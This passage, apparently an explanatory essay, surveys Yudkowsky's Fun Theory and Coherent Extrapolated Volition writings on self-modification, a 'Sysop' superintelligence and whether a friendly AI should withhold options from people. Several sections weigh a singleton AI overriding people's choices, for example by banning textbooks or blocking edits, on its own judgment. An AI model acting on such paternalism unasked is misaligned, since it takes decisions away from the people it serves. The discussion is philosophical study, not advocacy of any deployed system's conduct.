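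A man who wants to spend a week in a female body needs new reflexes and a new map of that body in his brain. If he is a martial arts master, he loses his mastery until he practices for another year or an AI adjusts his skills. Connecting the new body to his pleasure centers does not change whom he is attracted to, so he remains a man wearing a female body "like a suit of clothing". Going further would require rearranging billions of neurons. Yudkowsky did not think that, if this happened to him overnight, he would call the woman who woke up "me".

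Making the change gradually creates a new problem, because natural selection produced working male and female brains but never had to make the half-converted stages stable. A man changed into a woman would also have memories recorded using circuits that no longer exist in their old form. She might be unable to understand what she had felt as a man, or might be horrified by it. The best solution Yudkowsky could think of was to keep the male circuits alongside her new female ones, so that she could use either set. But no human has ever had a brain like that, so keeping her the same person would mean making her something other than an ordinary human.

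Transgender readers disagreed about the example. One trans woman objected that Yudkowsky was treating gendered behavior as hard-wired, whereas in her experience gender identity works like other social identities, such as religion. He answered that if brains had no sex, people whose bodies felt wrong could adopt the gender that matched their bodies. He added that a transgender reader had agreed with an earlier draft.

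Another commenter, a few years into transition, supported him from experience. Hormones had changed their body so much that they had to relearn how to run. Their brain's map of the body took about a year to catch up, and after that they could no longer remember how the old body had felt. A third wrote that many small changes, starting with smell and taste, had added up to "almost a completely different person".

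Scientists disagree about how far brains divide into male and female types. Joel, Berman and colleagues (2015), in *Sex beyond the genitalia*, examined scans of more than 1,400 brains and found that most had a mixture of features more common in men and features more common in women. Others replied that a computer can still usually identify a person's sex from the overall pattern. If the overlap is large, changing a brain from one sex to the other is a smaller edit than Yudkowsky supposed. But his worries about memory and unstable intermediate stages would apply to any sufficiently large edit, including adding an emotion that no human has ever had.

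### Not wanting to change back

Yudkowsky warned, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." This danger comes from edits that leave a person content while removing something they used to value, such as love for their children. It does not apply to every bad edit, since someone who had given themselves constant dread would be eager to get rid of it. One commenter gave the extreme case of someone who deletes their own intelligence and is then unable to regret it.

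Not wanting to change back doesn't show whether a change was good or bad. Someone who has recovered from depression does not want it back, but people may be just as content after a bad change. There must be some other way to tell good changes from bad ones, and Yudkowsky ended by asking what it was. He said only that replacing emotions at random would probably make things worse on average.

Doctors have already faced a small version of this question. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a man whose doctors had implanted an electrode in a part of his brain involved in reward to treat his obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Turning up the current made him happier. The doctors settled on a level that controlled his anxiety and left his mood about normal, and they refused when he then asked for a little more so that he could feel happier in the coming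 weeks.

He had already felt the effect of the higher settings, so he was not asking out of ignorance, and it is hard to say exactly what was wrong with his request. The doctors never left him at the higher level long enough to find out whether he would have refused to come back down.

People's values also change without any technology. One commenter pointed out that this happens all the time, and that people are usually glad of it because their new goals are better by their new standards. Another replied that few people drift into sadism, and that those who do lack godlike powers. Ordinary change is also mostly slow enough for friends to notice and argue, while an edit could remove a person's empathy in an afternoon.

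### Deciding who counts as oneself, and trying changes out

One reply to *Changing Emotions* was that no objective fact settles whether a later person is still the same one. People's intuitions about this evolved for ordinary cases, and when those intuitions give no answer, people can choose one. On this view, anyone who wants to try being female should "just decide that it's still you". This may well answer someone who fears that a large edit would be a kind of death. It doesn't address the other dangers, such as an edit that makes the person cruel or insane.

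Another commenter argued that nobody can avoid change, since adolescence, falling in love and strokes all alter people, and that leaving emotions alone while intelligence and surroundings change is risky too. The commenter proposed temporary trials. A person would take on a new emotional makeup for an hour, a year or even a century, with an end date that the altered self could not change. They would then return to their original state, with their memories as intact as possible, and decide whether to make the new makeup permanent.

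Trying a change temporarily is better than refusing it or making it permanent at once, because the original self gets to decide after learning what the change is like. This works less well for large changes, because the restored person has to judge from memories that may make little sense to the old brain. Yudkowsky raised the same problem about changing sex. A fixed end date is also a form of self-binding, so it raises the same doubt about whether a past self should overrule a later one. The commenter conceded that they might still choose a state they now considered wrong. Short trials of small changes avoid most of these difficulties, but they would miss any harm that takes years to appear.

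## What a friendly AI should offer, and who decides

Someone has to decide which edits people can have, even for a trial. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought the person asking for an edit should decide. His *Creating Friendly AI* described a friendly AI as one that does what people ask as long as it hurts nobody else. He expected a friendly superintelligence to become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. It would offer everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and moving their mind onto a computer, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System to use. After that it would do whatever people asked, and he explicitly included upgrading them to superintelligence.

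The Sysop would refuse to kill anyone, to upgrade people against their will, or to let them take more than their share of resources. These refusals protect people from one another, but nothing would stop people from ruining their own minds. On this point the Sysop resembles the Sophotechs in Wright's novel. Yudkowsky offered the scenario as his own forecast, which a friendly AI might find reasons to reject.

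Within three years he had moved away from this view. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined giving a man named Fred a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous but grants it if Fred insists. He saw little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". He used to rule out even the slightest interference without consent, he wrote, but was no longer sure.

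### Why he changed his mind

He explained the change in *Devil's Offers*. He knew a man who drove across the country because flying scared him, although flying the same distance is much safer. The man wanted his own hands on the steering wheel. Yudkowsky thought people like the idea of a future full of options for the same reason. They can tell themselves that they would not choose any of the horrors they imagine. But this is only reassuring if people choose well, which he had come to doubt.

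Yudkowsky also admitted that he had avoided considering whether a superintelligence might be right to withhold some choices, mainly because he would have had to defend the idea to other people. Instead, he told them that a superintelligence would surely respect their decisions, and he came to believe it himself.

The confession explains why he held the old view but does not show that it was false, since a belief can be easy to defend because it is true. The driving example is a better argument, but it depends on accident statistics, and nobody has statistics on how superintelligences treat the people in their care. Yudkowsky replied that people are wary because they have only known human rulers, who have poor incentives and whom power tends to corrupt. A superintelligence need not share those flaws. This suggests that a trustworthy one is possible, but it does not help anyone recognize one.

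### Difficult locks

One of Yudkowsky's alternatives was to leave every power within reach but make the dangerous ones hard to get. People who wanted to stimulate their own pleasure centers would have to work out for themselves where those were and build their own surgical tools. For the most dangerous edits, they would have to do the science as well as the engineering. He suggested that a singleton, a single power in charge of the whole world, might be justified in banning textbooks in certain fields. People would then learn to discard their own bad hypotheses and enjoy making discoveries. He joked that he was drifting into plots for science fiction novels, but he kept the general principle in *31 Laws of Fun*.

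These locks would prevent some bad choices, because someone who needs ten years of study to make an edit cannot make it on impulse. But getting past one takes ability and persistence rather than good judgement. Suppose one person in ten can learn to edit a brain, and one in a hundred would use the skill to ruin themselves. If the two traits are unrelated, one in a hundred of those who get past the lock will still ruin themselves. The lock reduces both disasters and successful edits by nine-tenths.

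The lock does better than this if studying makes people wiser, or if foolish people give up sooner. Both seem plausible. But despair or obsession can also keep someone working for ten years, and doctors who understand opioids well sometimes become addicted to them. The exam in Wright's novel at least tests for sanity and honesty, though someone has to set and grade it.

To maintain the restriction, the singleton would also have to stop willing adults from teaching each other, because the first person to find the pleasure centers could tell everyone else. Yudkowsky wanted to let people use powers they had gained by themselves, but his plan would forbid them from sharing what they had learned.

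### Surroundings before minds

Yudkowsky advises changing people's surroundings before their minds, which would make some mental edits unnecessary. Today, a person who glances away for two seconds can end up in a wheelchair for life. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he suggested a world in which mistakes still hurt but the penalties are more proportionate. People there would have less to fear without having to alter their capacity for fear.

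Yudkowsky did not always follow his own rule about starting with the environment. He thought that men's qualities do not match what women want, or the other way round, and suggested nudging both until the problem became solvable. The Less Wrong contributor Alicorn (2012) objected to this inconsistency in *Local Ordinances of Fun*. In three minutes she listed outside changes that might help, including perfect birth control, better health and more privacy.

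Changing people's surroundings can harm them too. Yudkowsky gives the example of a completely realistic virtual world. He also observed that some people with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund never become strong, because they don't need to. Other problems come from the brain, and someone with severe depression may stay depressed even in the most pleasant surroundings.

Yudkowsky prefers small changes to large ones, which limits the damage from each step. But many small changes can still add up to a large one, unless someone compares the result with the original person as well as with the previous version.

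### Rules instead of helpers

A superintelligence could do harm by helping people too much, even if it never altered their brains. In another Fun Theory post, *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants a person to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that they will earn $999,750, so it gives them $250. On one view, the person has earned 99.975% of the money, but on another, their work made no difference, because the AI would have made up any shortfall.

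On Yudkowsky's second view, an AI that gave the person $1,000,000 and left would interfere less with their life, even though it would be giving 4,000 times as much. The table compares these two policies with a fixed gift of $250.

| What the AI does | Total if the person earns nothing | Total if the person earns $999,750 |
|---|---|---|
| Tops up earnings to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
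| Gives $250 whatever happens | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives $1,000,000 whatever happens | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If the person earns *x* dollars, topping up leaves them with whichever is larger, *x* or 1,000,000, so extra work doesn't increase their total until they earn more than a million. A fixed gift leaves them with *x* plus a constant, so every extra dollar they earn adds a dollar to their total. Someone who saw only the $250 payment could not tell which policy the AI was following. As one commenter noted, the policies differ in what the AI would have done if the person had worked harder or less hard.

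Yudkowsky's solution was for the superintelligence to provide a world with better rules and then leave people alone in it. He took the idea partly from the law, where courts follow precedent so that people can predict the consequences of their actions and plan accordingly. People pray to gods for favors, but they don't ask gravity to ignore their airplane, because they know gravity doesn't adjust to individuals. In his 2004 paper, he had already proposed a small set of such rules that would work like laws of nature and that anyone could learn in a reasonable time. He wanted to get rid of aging, which he counted as one of the present world's rules.

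Yudkowsky did not say what the rules for self-modification should be. One possibility is to make every edit a temporary trial, like those a commenter proposed for new emotions. This rule would apply to everyone equally, and no machine would have to judge anyone's reasons for wanting an edit.

A commenter doubted that the rules people want could be as simple as gravity, which acts on mass, an easily defined quantity. A rule against ruinous edits would have to distinguish removing someone's depression from removing their conscience, and no simple physical quantity separates the two. Applying the rule might require an intelligence, and people would then live under the kind of mind that the rules were supposed to replace. A time limit avoids this problem, but it interrupts good edits as well as bad ones.

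Stable rules can also be bad. The Golden Oecumene's law against interference is short, easy to understand and the same for everyone, but the Sophotechs let Hyacinth die because of it. Yudkowsky accepted that everything would depend on choosing the rules well at the start.

### What Fred would want

To choose good rules, or guide a person through a series of upgrades, an AI needs some idea of what people would want if they understood their options. Yudkowsky called this their extrapolated volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

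Supplying a missing fact is not always enough to work out what someone wants. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but he really just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. He therefore proposed extrapolating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

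Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first. At a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be more cautious about pushing people toward something the further ahead it was predicting their values. He imagined an 80% chance that people's far-future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. This would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecake, but not to fill their lives with it. An AI that followed this principle when guiding upgrades would fairly readily block edits that people would predictably regret, but would seldom press anyone to make one. Later in the same paper, he decided that the principle should not necessarily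 be part of the AI's starting design, and that people might adopt it afterwards.

Predicted regret is a poor test for the edits that worried Yudkowsky in *Changing Emotions*, because people would not want to reverse them. The AI would have to work out what the unedited person would want if they knew more and thought better. But Yudkowsky described extrapolation as estimating the result of a series of upgrades, such as adding knowledge to a mind, giving it a year to think and letting it grow up for fifty years. The AI would therefore be imagining a modified person to find out which modifications the person should have.

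This has some hope of working, because the AI can imagine a failure without hurting anyone, provided that the simulation is not detailed enough to be a person itself. But the AI still has to tell growing up from going wrong. Yudkowsky's method was to start with Fred's present idea of wisdom, ask what a better-informed Fred would mean by the word, and then ask that Fred the same question. Real people might try to escape the problem of growing up in the same gradual way, and this method can also go astray if an early step is bad.

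Personal guidance also conflicts with the proposal for stable rules. An AI that predicts Fred's choices and picks his next upgrade is much like the AI that tops up his income. Yudkowsky seems to have wanted something more limited. He hoped extrapolated volition would provide emergency help and give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he thought an AI that argued with people about what they really wanted would harm them.

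### Whom to trust with the decision

In the comments on *Harmful Options*, Hanson asked whom people would trust to remove their choices, and whether that agent would be justified in doing so even if they didn't trust it. Yudkowsky answered that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who have not chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents, because they know much more than their children and have natural motives to care for them, and because humanity has long experience of the arrangement. He added that things are different for minds beyond the human level.

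A superintelligence would know more than the people it looked after, and a friendly one would care about them by definition. But people know from experience that parents can usually be trusted, and they have no experience of being looked after by a superintelligence.

In *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky asked whether someone dealing with a superintelligence kind enough to care about them would be wise to second-guess its view of who should decide. Doing so might be unwise if they knew it was kind. But people would have to establish its kindness before giving it power, using the same fallible judgement that he told them to distrust.

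In 2004 Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He thought the judge might reject a good future, because any future much better than the present will contain things that horrify people today, just as Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of modern life.

Another commenter on *Harmful Options* found it "deeply creepy" to hear such talk from someone who planned to build an AI that would be in charge of the world. Yudkowsky said this commenter often misrepresented him and declined to answer.

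### When a missing option is somebody's fault

In a related complaint about *31 Laws of Fun*, Alicorn argued that if a superintelligence runs the world, people who cannot have something will know that somebody decided they should not have it. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's comparison with gravity, because nobody chose gravity, while a superintelligence could lift its own rules at any time.

She expected to resent a challenge that an AI could remove, much as she had resented busywork at school. She did not want to eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savanna while she learned to fire pots for cooking. If she had to whittle a flute before she could play one, she would sing instead, which she thought would be sad. She also stressed how much people differ. Some enjoy making everything themselves, and a world designed for them would disappoint her.

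One of her readers suggested a compromise in which people keep everything they already have and only need to earn new things. This works quite well for self-modification because nobody can yet rewrite their own mind, so nobody would lose that power. Another reader proposed fitting the rules to each individual without letting individuals choose them. That would respect people's differences, but the rules, unlike gravity, would no longer be the same for everyone.

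Vladimir Nesov replied that Yudkowsky meant Fun Theory to help people notice the flaws in proposed utopias, not to be a list of rules for an AI to enforce. Nesov said an AI's designers should give it a way to work out what the rules should be, which is what Yudkowsky intended extrapolated volition to do.

This answers part of Alicorn's complaint. If people who knew more and thought better would still hate having to earn their flutes, the AI would not make them do it. But the 2004 proposal extrapolates the wishes of humanity as a whole, and 10% of people with strong, clear wishes might outweigh 60% with weak, confused ones. Yudkowsky's first version of the scheme would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Other people's wishes could therefore rule out an edit that Alicorn would want even after full reflection.

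One libertarian-leaning questioner asked why the AI should not follow each person's own volition. Yudkowsky replied that humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back, so any mistake in setting up the individual system would be permanent. For instance, a system that looked only at what infants want might never lead them to become human adults. He expected humanity to adopt a bill of rights, but he refused to write one into the AI because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The 2004 proposal neither guarantees nor denies a right to self-modification, and it leaves open whether an older and wiser mind should be free to return to the psychology of a six-year-old.

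The programmers also have to define extrapolated volition by choosing whose minds to include, which improvements to imagine and how far to take them. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," Yudkowsky wrote. He hoped the first definition would only need to be good enough for the AI to work out which definition people would prefer and adopt it. He admitted that different starting points might lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own standard. If the first attempt gave a bad result, he would allow the programmers perhaps three tries in all. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

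The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the proposal was better than the institute's earlier guidelines, which used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. But he complained that it neglected the politics of the period before superintelligence arrives, when people would choose the definition and the programmers.

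Under extrapolated volition, Alicorn's question therefore applies to whoever writes the definition. This is probably still better than having the same people choose everyone's options one by one, as long as the definition can be corrected later. But anyone refused an edit could still trace the refusal to a decision particular people made.

### Later versions of the question

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagined a world in which technology has solved the practical problems and human nature has become completely malleable, and asked what would then give life a purpose. People there could edit away their boredom instead of finding something interesting to do. Yudkowsky feared edits that go wrong, but Bostrom's question arises even if every edit works as intended. This suggests that some limits on self-modification might be worth keeping even if they weren't needed for safety, because they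 would give people something to work for. Alicorn would presumably call this busywork too, unless people had chosen the limits themselves.

In 2025, contributors to Less Wrong disagreed about whether an AI should settle such matters at all. Two had argued that conflict between people's values is part of what gives life meaning, and that AI should help communities manage their disputes instead of making them disappear. A commenter defended Yudkowsky, arguing that extrapolated volition does not require people to agree, since the AI would help only where their wishes coincide. The commenter also quoted *Free to Optimize* to show that Yudkowsky wanted people to steer their own lives within good constraints. One of the original contributors replied that a system that resolves people's conflicts for them may destroy something they value, because some of the meaning comes from taking part.

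If that is right, people might be better off arguing out the rules for self-modification themselves than receiving perfect ones from a machine. They would make more mistakes that way, including some edits that nobody could reverse.
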